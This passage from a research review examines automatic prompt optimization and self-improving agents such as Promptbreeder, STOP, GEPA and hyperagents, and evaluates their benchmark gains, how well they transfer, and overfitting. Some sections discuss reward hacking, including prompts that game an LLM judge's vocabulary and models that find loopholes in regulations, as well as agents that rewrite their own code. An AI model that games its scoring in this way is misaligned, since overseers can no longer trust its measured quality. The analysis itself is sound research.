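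The largest benefit came from starting with varied task prompts instead of the bare task description, a step that involves no improved mutation prompt. On GSM8K, starting with random mutation prompts gave worse results than starting every unit with the same one, which the researchers had written: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

A separate test used ETHOS, a dataset of online comments for detecting hate speech, with the deliberately useless task description "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%. Without random initial task prompts, random initial mutation prompts and hyper-mutation, it scored 68.7%. Restoring hyper-mutation raised the score to 70.4%, then restoring the random mutation prompts raised it to 73.7%. Restoring the random task prompts added the remaining 8 points or so. Hyper-mutation accounts for less than 2 of the roughly 13 points, though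 its share could differ if the components were restored in another order.

Removing the Lamarckian operator caused the largest drop, cutting the score to 64.6%. This operator had the lowest success rate on GSM8K, but when the description does not state the task, the model can only infer it from correct answers. An operator's success rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much a system needs it.

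One more comparison comes from 24 small language tasks, such as finding rhymes. Fernando and colleagues ran a version of Promptbreeder with the fixed mutation prompt from Zhou and colleagues' Automatic Prompt Engineer, which asks for a variation with the same meaning. The full system did better on 21 tasks, tied on two and lost on one. The fixed version also created its first task prompts differently, however, and a request to preserve the meaning leaves little room for improvement. (Promptbreeder's 83.9% on GSM8K, from the one-word prompt "SOLUTION", likewise beat OPRO's 80.2%, but those methods differ in many other ways.)

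These results are good evidence for using varied mutation prompts, but they do not show that mutation prompts get better by building on earlier ones. A direct test would compare the ordinary system with an otherwise identical one that writes an entirely new mutation prompt at every step. None of the ablations does this.

### STOP: a score for the improver

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, give the improver a score of its own. Their improver is a program I that calls a language model L to improve some other piece of code. It receives a starting solution s and a function u that scores solutions, and it returns a new solution, I(u, s, L). The improver's meta-score is the average score of the solutions it returns over a set of tasks D:

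û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), with the sum taken over every task (u, s) in D.

The self-reference comes from giving the improver its own source code as the solution, with the meta-score as the function to raise:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

The seed improver, I₀, prompts the model for several improved versions and returns the one that scores highest. When the model revises this program, its prompt contains the improver's code and a general description of the meta-score, but none of the tasks in D. The model therefore has to look for generally useful search strategies. GPT-4 proposed several well-known ones, including beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on and fewer later.

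The main test task was learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average meta-score on fresh instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues then applied one of the better improvers, from a run of four rounds, to five other tasks without further changes.

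| Task | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is much stronger evidence than the Promptbreeder results that the method of improvement itself got better, because the improver was tested on tasks that weren't used to develop it. However, the baseline is easy to beat, since the seed improver requests solutions only once.

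The same loop made things worse with weaker models. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%, and the average result fell. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes, such as randomly replacing bits of text, that did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code. Some broken improvers returned their input unchanged, so they could never repair themselves. Results also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more gradually.

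The meta-score also has a gap, because it measures how well an improver works on ordinary tasks. Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver may get better at those tasks without getting better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to close this gap by guiding its search with a measure of an agent's clade, which is the agent together with its descendants. An agent with mediocre results can then remain valuable if its successors do well. Promptbreeder gives its mutation prompts credit for their successors' results only by accident.

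### Optimizing the optimizer's instructions

*metaTextGrad* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of meta-score as STOP, but to improve an optimizer's prompts rather than its code. TextGrad's optimizer normally has very general instructions to improve "any other text-based variable", whatever the task. In metaTextGrad, a third model reads a few examples of the task and rewrites those instructions. The program then runs a full round of prompt optimization with the new instructions and keeps them if the resulting system scores higher on the validation cases. A further step searches for good combinations of optimizers.

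The effect was clearest on Dyck Languages, a task where the model must supply missing closing brackets. Rewriting the instructions of TextGrad's optimizer raised the test accuracy of the system it produced from 10% to 24%. ADAS-TG, an optimizer that also redesigns the sequence of model calls, went from 16% to 37%. The search for combinations found nothing better, so all the gain came from new instructions. Over four benchmarks, metaTextGrad averaged 53%, against 47% for the best competing optimizer, although it lost to MIPROv2 on abstract algebra.

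The evidence for transfer is mixed. Xu and colleagues used the optimizer they had tuned with GPT-4o-mini to build a system for Claude 3 Haiku. The system scored 35% on Dyck Languages, compared with 34% for the untuned ADAS-TG. An optimizer tuned on graduate-level science questions scored 77% on abstract algebra, better than the 71% from the optimizer tuned on algebra itself, but the test had only 40 questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

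metaTextGrad cannot show compounding, because it adds one level and stops. The researchers designed the model's instructions for rewriting the optimizer, and these never change. Xu and colleagues suggest optimizing them too, but that would only move the fixed point up another level.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A system can avoid needing an endless stack of improvers if the improver can also modify itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) does this with coding agents that edit their own code. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The 2025 system instead tests each change and keeps an archive of agents that new versions can branch from. Since editing an agent is a coding task, a better coder should also be better at self-modification. People still wrote the rules for maintaining the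 archive and choosing which agents to branch from, and a fixed procedure determines what each agent works on next.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The underlying language model stays frozen. This brought no advantage on coding. Accuracy on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with 14.2% to 30.7% for the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

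Letting the system improve its meta agent made a large difference outside coding. In one task, the agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. After 100 rounds, hyperagents scored 0.710, while the same system with its original meta agent kept fixed scored 0.0. This control tests what the Promptbreeder ablations could not, but the original meta agent was very simple. The starting task agent also scored 0.0, because it did not give its answers in the required format. A Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had adapted to the task scored 0.590, and the difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant.

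The next experiment provides the best evidence that a method of improvement can transfer. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents and gave the frozen agents 50 rounds to produce a good grader.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain on the test set |
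|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, the hyperagents had added tools for tracking scores from round to round and a memory for recording what had worked. One hyperagent stored a warning that a recent change had "over-corrected" the paper reviewer, which was now accepting 94% of papers. Such tools are useful for almost any task, which makes the transfer plausible.

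### Do the gains compound?

The hyperagents' head start did not last. When Zhang and colleagues let agents modify themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 on mathematics grading and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experienced agents had already gained 0.630 in 50 rounds with their meta agents frozen, so the longer run added very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that further gains become harder at higher scores. That may be right, but better methods of improvement still mostly brought the agents to the same level sooner. The researchers write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

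Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a similar test on agents for AI research. Over eight days their system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. The counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, because 100 unrelated random grades would also be expected to set about four new records after the first. The results on four benchmarks that played no part in selection are more convincing, because there the final agent matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years. However, the agent accepted at step 47 did better than the final one from step 85 on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

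In this run, the agent being revised got better at research, but the human-built agent proposed every rewrite. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the improved agents propose rewrites instead, it continued to find acceptable ones. They could not tell whether it did this better than the human-built agent, because each trial requires a long and expensive run, and chance affects both the rewrites and their grades. A claim that the improvements compound depends on this comparison, which has no clear result so far.

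All of these experiments also kept the measure of success fixed. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an exception, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Its designers argue that a fixed test may stop being valid as agents improve. But when the test changes too, a rising score doesn't by itself show that the agents are getting better, and checking whether they are requires a separate fixed test.

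## How large are the gains, and do they carry over?

Published gains from prompt optimization range from zero to more than 30 percentage points on a single benchmark. They tend to be large when the starting prompt is bad or leaves out something the task requires, and small when a person has written it carefully or the model already does well. An optimized prompt often helps other models too, though usually less than it helps the model it was optimized for.

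### Benchmark results

On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, OPRO's 80.2% and Promptbreeder's 83.9% compare with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step".

*GEPA* reports a wider comparison, against MIPROv2 and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times, then adjusts its weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. The table gives test scores in per cent for Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer involve searching Wikipedia. PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing a user's private details, IFBench tests how well a system follows precise instructions, and the last two benchmarks test mathematics.

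| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beats GRPO by about 6 points on average and by 19 points on HotpotQA, a lead the paper's summary rounds up to 20%. Nearly all of the average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. GEPA's lead on the other four benchmarks averages less than one point, and GRPO wins by 6 points on one of them, AIME-2025.

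The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs of the system also comes from one benchmark, IFBench. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark, while GEPA found its best IFBench prompt after 678. But that search took 3,593 runs in total. If you count whole searches, GEPA still used between 3 and 13 times fewer runs than GRPO.

On average, GEPA beats MIPROv2 by 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and by 6.6 points with GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%.

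### Simpler methods often do as well

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reran GEPA on the same benchmarks and models and found similar average gains of 11.4 points with Qwen3 8B and 10.9 with GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA again beat MIPROv2, by 4 to 5 points. This is good evidence that the gains are real, but Chen also tested how much of them depends on GEPA's mechanisms.

For this test, Chen used a much simpler loop. The optimizer model writes each prompt after reading a few random training examples, the program scores it on a small validation set, and the loop keeps the highest-scoring prompt. The model gets no earlier prompts, scores or records of mistakes. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this loop averaged 61.1%, the same as GEPA, with 55% fewer runs and 32% lower cost. With Qwen3 8B, it averaged 62.1%, against 62.5% for GEPA.

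The averages match because the two methods are good at different tasks. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and almost 5 on LiveBench-Math, while the simple loop led by 5 on HoVer and 4 on PUPA. The number of runs explains part of this difference. On HoVer, the simple loop was behind until Chen gave it as many runs as GEPA. On HotpotQA, giving the simple loop six times as many runs cut GEPA's lead to 1.3 points with GPT-4.1 Mini but did not help with Qwen3 8B. Chen suggests that GEPA's traces help the optimizer model locate the step that failed, though the experiment did not test this separately.

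*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different simple method. A strong "teacher" model reads feedback and revises one prompt repeatedly, without a population or a Pareto front. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer runs, and its advantage grew with the strength of the teacher. Elaborate search probably compensates for an optimizer model that writes weak revisions. This would also explain why OPRO needed its scored history with the PaLM models of 2023, while Chen's unguided loop did well with newer models.

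Older methods lose much of their advantage when evaluations are scarce. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) tested adapted versions of OPRO, Promptbreeder, TextGrad and plain sampling with 30 evaluations each, using Llama 3.1 8B as the executor model. On GSM8K, all four finished between 81.8% and 83.3%. Across ten tasks, Promptbreeder matched or beat plain sampling in only 44% of paired runs. But Promptbreeder normally uses far more than 30 evaluations, so its population had little time to evolve. The scores also come from the same questions the methods used to choose their prompts.

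### Prompt search or weight training?

GEPA's lead over GRPO doesn't show whether it is better to change the prompt or the weights, because GRPO used only scores, while GEPA's optimizer model also read the evaluator's comments. Wahi suggests separating three things when such comparisons disagree: the behaviour a method can produce, how efficiently it finds that behaviour, and how much information the feedback contains.

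How well prompt optimization works depends on the task. Chang and Chen found that GRPO did better than prompt optimization on some interactive games. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) describes a hidden drawback of a prompt that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B to play tic-tac-toe. The prompt raised the model's Elo rating modestly, but the model had mostly learned to repeat a few lines of play. In 200 games against one opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6.

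*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares the approaches by testing whether each could rediscover loopholes in regulations that lawmakers had since closed. Reinforcement learning found more of them, with fewer false leads, than the search methods that left the weights unchanged. EvoPrompt's loopholes scored highest for severity but much lower for specificity and feasibility, and the researchers attributed the severity to invented strategies. Weight training may suit this task better because finding loopholes takes many different strategies, which are hard to fit into one reusable instruction.

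Prompt search sometimes fails to improve on the original prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) aimed to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions about as often as people do. It tested GEPA as an alternative to training the weights, with GPT-5 mini as the optimizer model and a score of 1 whenever Qwen3-8B's verdict matched a person's. No revision beat the original prompt in about 8,000 scored answers. *p1* (2026) reports that the success of prompt optimization depends on how the scores vary. If the scores of repeated answers under one prompt differ more than the average scores of two prompts do, the better prompt is hard to identify. That may have happened here, since people judging the same action often disagree.

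Reinforcement learning can also help after a prompt has been trained into the weights, or during the search. StablePrompt, a 2024 method, trains the weights of the optimizer model as it writes prompts. Chen found that freezing those weights gave about the same results on classification tasks at a third of the cost, but that training them added about 2 points on text generation and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

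GEPA and GRPO also work together. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because no answer scores above the average. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find prompts that help with these hard problems, then trains the model on the successful answers. This gave higher validation accuracy than GRPO alone.

### The starting prompt

GEPA can fail when its starting prompt is bad enough. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started it on GSM8K from a deliberately defective prompt, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own method, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same prompt, so the model could do the task.

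Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to GEPA diagnosing failures and rewriting the prompt in one step. The optimizer model writes a new prompt without stating its diagnosis in a labelled form, so nobody can check the diagnosis, and a wrong one can misdirect the whole search. In VISTA, one agent proposes several labelled explanations for the failures and another rewrites the prompt. VISTA tests the explanations side by side on small batches. It usually follows the most promising one, but sometimes picks another at random or restarts from a new prompt. This seems a sensible remedy for a stuck search, although the result doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the restarts.

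Optimizers tend to gain less when the starting prompt is already good. GEPA's experiments started from very plain prompts, such as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Giummarra and colleagues found in a pilot that neither GEPA nor SkillOpt could improve a prompt that a person had already tuned, so they used one-line starting prompts in their main study to leave more room for improvement. A gain over such a prompt shows what automation can add to a minimal instruction, but it is little evidence of whether automation writes better prompts than a skilled person.

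The same study shows that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the likely gain. GEPA raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but brought no improvement on HotpotQA with either model. HotpotQA had produced the largest gains in GEPA's own tests, where the system had to search for the relevant articles and the optimized prompt described what to search for. Giummarra and colleagues supplied the two relevant paragraphs along with eight irrelevant ones, so that advice would have been useless. On MATH-500, DeepSeek improved mainly because the new prompt got it to finish its answers in a form the scoring program could read, whereas Qwen got more of the answers right.

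### Weak models and strong ones

Weak models are poor optimizers. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) had each model write its own instructions for GSM8K and compared the best one with "Let's think step by step."

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32.8% | 31.2% |
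| LLaMA-2 70B | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |

OPRO did worse than the standard phrase with three of the four open models. OPRO's final instruction for LLaMA-2 70B was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The wording of the meta-prompt also had a large effect, with LLaMA-2 13B producing instructions that scored from 10.4% to 31.2% across four versions.

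Size alone doesn't explain these failures. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, is much smaller than LLaMA-2 70B, but it gained almost 10 points on average when it wrote its own prompts in GEPA's experiments. Newer small models are better at following instructions and analysing mistakes, and GEPA gives them more information than a list of scores.

At the other extreme, a model may have nothing left to gain. *The Bitter Lesson Eats 'System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning'*, a blog post by lydianottingham, describes an informal test on maths questions that Claude Opus 4.5 already answered perfectly. GPT-4o-mini had to critique the prompt with no wrong answers to examine, so it invented faults such as "too vague." The prompts grew longer and the score stayed at 100%. The benchmark was too easy to show whether a better prompt could help the model on other tasks. Even a very strong model cannot guess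 a company's private rules, so a prompt that supplies them could still help.

There is little direct evidence on the strongest current models. The MATH-500 results show that optimization can still help capable reasoning models released in 2026, at least when it starts from a one-line prompt.

### Using the prompt on another model

*GEPA* reports that prompts Qwen3 8B wrote for itself raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts written with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. They also did better than prompts that MIPROv2 and TextGrad had tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. Half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by almost 28 points, while scores on IFBench and LiveBench-Math rose by only 1 to 2. The HotpotQA prompts give advice on which articles to look for, which is useful to any model that has to search. Chang and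 Chen also found that optimized prompts helped other models, especially those in the same family.

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, are more pessimistic. They used a simplified version of GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 on graduate-level science questions and on algebra proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They then gave the same prompts to three other models and concluded that the gains rest on "model-specific heuristics" that fail elsewhere.

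The samples are too small to support this conclusion. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/36, so each benchmark probably had 36 test problems. The table converts the results to problems solved out of 72.

| Model | First prompt in the run | Optimized prompt | Best-practice prompt written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 67 | 66 |
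| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 47 | 49 |

With the optimized prompt, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the model that wrote it, each answered five more problems correctly. The prompt did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of its content was general advice, such as when to use a standard theorem about polynomials, and was not specific to DeepSeek. The optimized prompt beat the handwritten one by one to five problems on three models and lost by two on the fourth. A prompt should therefore be tested on each new model, since it may or may not work there.

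### What a reported gain should state

A gain is hard to judge without the full text and score of the baseline prompt. Before optimization, Qwen3 8B scored 27.3% on AIME-2025 in GEPA's experiments and 47.3% in Chen's. This difference probably comes from the run settings, and it is four times the gain that GEPA originally reported for that model and benchmark. It also helps to compare against a prompt that a competent person has worked on, and Chen recommends adding a simple generate-and-select loop and reporting the cost of each method.

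Gains must be measured on held-out cases, because scores on the cases used to select a prompt can overstate them. In Chen's IFBench test with GPT-4.1 Mini, the winning prompt scored 96.7% on the validation cases used to select it but 51.5% on the test set, only about 3 points above the starting prompt's 48.1%. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 40% to 80% on the development set but only from 20% to 50% on the test set. When Giummarra and colleagues ran SkillOpt on HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B, the score for overlap with the right answer rose by almost 16 points on the selection set but fell by 3 on the test set.

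A report should also give the number of complete optimization runs and the spread between them, since one run may be lucky. Chen's results for GEPA and the simple loop are mostly single runs, so their tie is only approximate. Lin and colleagues repeated every search 30 times. On MMLU, Promptbreeder averaged 50.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 points either way. With 30 runs, that interval implies that single runs typically landed about 12 points from the average. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives a little over 1 point. One run might therefore be enough to detect a 5-point gain on GSM8K, but it would be almost useless for detecting one on MMLU.

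*AdaGEPA* (2026), a good example of how to report a comparison, describes a version of GEPA that chooses more carefully which feedback the optimizer model reads. The researchers ran both versions from the same random seeds, froze the resulting prompts, and tested them on dialogues not used in the search. With half as many runs, the new version's prompts scored 7.7 points higher on services that had appeared during the search and 5.2 points higher on services that had not.

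## What objective does the loop actually pursue?

A prompt-optimization loop searches for the prompt with the highest average score on one set of cases, as computed by one scoring program. The people who run it want a prompt that works well on every input the system will receive. A high score is evidence of such a prompt, but it can also come from luck with the cases or a fault in the scoring.

### Quality, score and the gap between them

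Wahi supplies a notation for the difference. R(x, y) is the true quality of an output y for an input x, and R̂(x, y) is the score that the output gets. A system π then has a true quality J and a proxy, or stand-in, Ĵ:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)].

Ĵ(π) and J(π) are both averages over all the inputs the system will receive and the outputs it will produce. The gap between them is g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π). Nobody can observe J directly, so a company has to estimate it with separate tests or expert review, which are also subject to error.

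The loop cannot observe Ĵ either, because it has only n cases. If Ĵₙ is the average score on those cases, the loop's figure differs from the true quality by

Ĵₙ − J = (Ĵₙ − Ĵ) + (Ĵ − J).

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows. The second is measurement error, which more cases of the same kind do not reduce.

*GEPA* aims to maximize Ĵ, the expected value of a metric over all tasks. Its algorithm returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set, Ĵₙ. Ĵ equals J only if the metric is perfect. The metric also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model, cuts off long answers and extracts the result. If the company changes the harness or the judge, the loop has a new objective, even with the same model and cases.

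A gap between score and true accuracy is harmless if it is the same for every candidate, because a score that is always 5 points too high still ranks the prompts correctly. If the gap differs between candidates, the score can rank them incorrectly. The invented figures below show three edits to a ticket sorter whose score and true accuracy both start at 80%.

| Edit to the prompt | New score | New true accuracy |
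|---|---|---|
| A rule to sort by what the customer wants done | 87% | 86% |
| A rule that fits the odd wording of a few test tickets | 87% | 80% |
| A rule that copies a labelling mistake in the test tickets | 87% | 74% |

The loop receives the same score each time, so it has no basis for selecting the first edit. Wahi treats a rising score with falling quality as the typical sign of overoptimization, but also counts exploits that leave quality unchanged. In one example, a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly.

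Only testing on new cases can distinguish the first edit from the second. In Giummarra and colleagues' MATH-500 runs with DeepSeek, GEPA's gain held up on the test problems, while SkillOpt's shrank to 0.4 points.

### The luck of the winner

Picking the highest of many scores favours lucky prompts, as with the 50 equally good ticket prompts described earlier. Suppose a loop scores 50 candidates on 100 cases each, and every candidate has a true accuracy of exactly 80%. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from 80%, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the best of 50 lies about 2.25 standard errors above the average. The winner would score about 89%, a false gain of 9 points.

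All the candidates answer the same cases, so their scores are not independent, and an easy set of cases raises every score. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, half of the variance is shared and does not affect which candidate wins. The other half has a standard error of 4 × √0.5, or about 2.8 points, so the expected false gain falls to about 6.4 points.

Real candidates also differ in quality, which makes part of the winner's lead genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how large that part is. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e is the standard deviation of each candidate's own luck, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

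h² = s² / (s² + e²).

With s = 4 points and e = 2.8 points, the highest-scoring of 50 candidates would appear 11 points better than the average candidate but would actually be about 7 points better, so about two-thirds of its lead would be real. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 cases, the real share of the lead ranged from 1% to 51%.

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for GSM8K and for two classification tasks, TREC (types of question) and Banking77 (requests to a bank). In each round, the model read the current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured accuracy separately on 600 held-out questions. In a study with hypotheses fixed in advance, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy when the loop used 16 cases,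 and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

Using more cases made the figure more accurate every time, but improved the prompt only sometimes. On TREC, the smallest model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 cases to 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, the number of cases made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained much.

When the loop reuses the same cases, a prompt that won partly by luck becomes the current instruction, and later candidates must beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It may keep the loop from accepting some harmful edits, but it may also block real improvements, and their data do not show which effect is larger.

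#### OPRO and GEPA

OPRO scores up to 1,600 candidates on the same 260 or so GSM8K problems. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the best of 1,600 equally good and independent candidates would score about 8 points above its true accuracy. The actual overestimate should be much smaller, because many of OPRO's candidates vary earlier ones and give similar answers. Its runs on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, used at most 50 problems per task, which gives a standard error of almost 6 points. The large gaps between OPRO's training and test accuracy came from these runs.

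OPRO's developers defended this reuse with runs on two tasks, averaged over three repetitions, in which validation accuracy followed training accuracy. They argue that overfitting does little harm when all candidates overfit by a similar amount, because the best prompt on the training problems is then also the best elsewhere. They still suggest using more training problems and stopping earlier.

That argument works for large differences. A prompt that scores 78% on 260 problems is almost certainly better than one that scores 60%. The argument is much weaker for the last few percentage points gained in a run, where the differences are about as large as the standard error. The averaged curves also show only that prompts tend to improve during a run, not that the top-ranked prompt is the best of the twenty in OPRO's list.

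GEPA's selection score has the same bias. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B as the executor model and 16 selection cases, then compared the gain on those cases with the gain on their 600 held-out questions.

| Task | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 selection cases and the same budget, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. When GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimized, the 16-case runs showed improvements of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Chance can still raise the selection score when little real improvement is left, so the score is most misleading for a prompt that is already good. GEPA's published gains do not have this bias because they come from separate test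 sets.

A larger selection set did not make GEPA's final prompts better in these tests. Scoring a candidate on 256 cases instead of 16 takes more answers, so the loop tries fewer candidates. After 2,250 scored answers, GEPA had about 91 programs in its pool with the small set and 9 with the large one.

A small sample can also mislead the optimizer model while it writes prompts. *MAGE* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts, written from 30 training examples, scored 34.0% on a test of 50 maths problems, against 62.4% for the original prompt. The paper attributes the drop to a cluster of similar failures that dominated what the optimizer model read and led it to prescribe a narrow strategy. With so few test problems the figures are rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point drop.

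### What the score leaves out

Even with unlimited cases, the loop would optimize the score. Suppose the quality of an output is the sum of a part that the score measures and a part that it leaves out, such as politeness or an honest statement of doubt. Two prompts whose outputs are equal on the measured part get the same score, however much they differ on the rest, so selection puts no direct pressure on the unmeasured part. That part can still change because it is connected to something the score measures, or because the optimizer model tends to change it when rewriting.

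Optimizing a prompt can also improve qualities that the score doesn't measure, such as speed. On MATH-500 with DeepSeek, Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA's prompt cut the average response time from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds. The score did reward completed answers, and a prompt that gets the model to finish will often get it to finish sooner.

Drchal (2026), in *Object Aligner*, tested the effect of an omission by changing only what the loop's score measured. Object Aligner is a program that compares a model's structured output with a correct reference. In one task, the executor model had to sort items by a property such as weight. One version of the score took their order into account, and the other checked only whether the right items were present, so a completely reversed list got full marks. Drchal ran GEPA ten times with each version and graded all the final prompts with the order-sensitive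 score.

| Task, with Gemma-4-26B as executor model | GEPA's score measured order | GEPA's score ignored order |
|---|---|---|
| Sort items by a stated property | 0.984 | 0.513 |
| Sort items by a property that the model must work out | 0.871 | 0.387 |
| Put the parts of a story in order (ROCStories) | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Plan a trip through several cities (Natural Plan) | 0.878 | 0.855 |

On the sorting tasks, prompts produced better ordering almost only when the score measured order. The trip planner is an exception because the available flights and days mostly determine which city comes next. A model that finds a valid trip has usually found the right order too, so the score does not need to measure order separately. Final grading with the order-aware score favours the prompts optimized for it, but Drchal reports that on the real datasets with an established measure, the results on that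 measure agreed in direction.

GEPA's optimizer model also reads comments, which can cover what the score omits. In another experiment, the task was to extract a network of concepts from biomedical text. The plain score ignored whether the connections led to the right concepts, while a second score checked them. Without comments, the prompts reached 0.280 using the plain score and 0.391 using the second. When the optimizer model also received a list of suggested corrections, the results were 0.442 and 0.468, respectively. The corrections covered wrong connections even when the plain score did not penalize them. Comments can therefore add a requirement to the prompt, but if the score ignores that requirement, selection will not stop a later edit from removing it.

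Measuring a requirement helps only if the optimizer model can find out how to meet it. On networks with arbitrary codes for names, using a score that checked the connections raised performance only from 0.599 to 0.622 without corrections, but from 0.754 to 0.963 with them.

### Does changing the prompt limit the damage?

Wahi compares three ways to raise a score: training the weights, rewriting the prompt, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Wahi uses the comparison to examine the idea that rewriting a prompt is safer than training weights because a few sentences can move a model only so far from its original behaviour.

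The comparison needs a measure of how far behaviour has moved. Wahi uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, d, which is zero when the new system gives every output the same probability as the old one and grows as the probabilities differ. Let M be the width of the range in which the scoring error R̂ − R can lie. If the error is always between −0.5 and +0.5, then M = 1. The gap can change by at most M times the share of probability that has moved, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that share to √(d/2). Therefore

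|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2),

where π₀ is the original system. With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the gap can change by at most 0.1.

This limit holds, but it is hard to use for prompts. Training can include a penalty that keeps d small, and for best-of-n sampling d is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Even n = 4 allows the gap to change by 0.56. No similar formula gives d from the length of a prompt edit, because one line can change nearly every answer and a long paragraph can change almost none.

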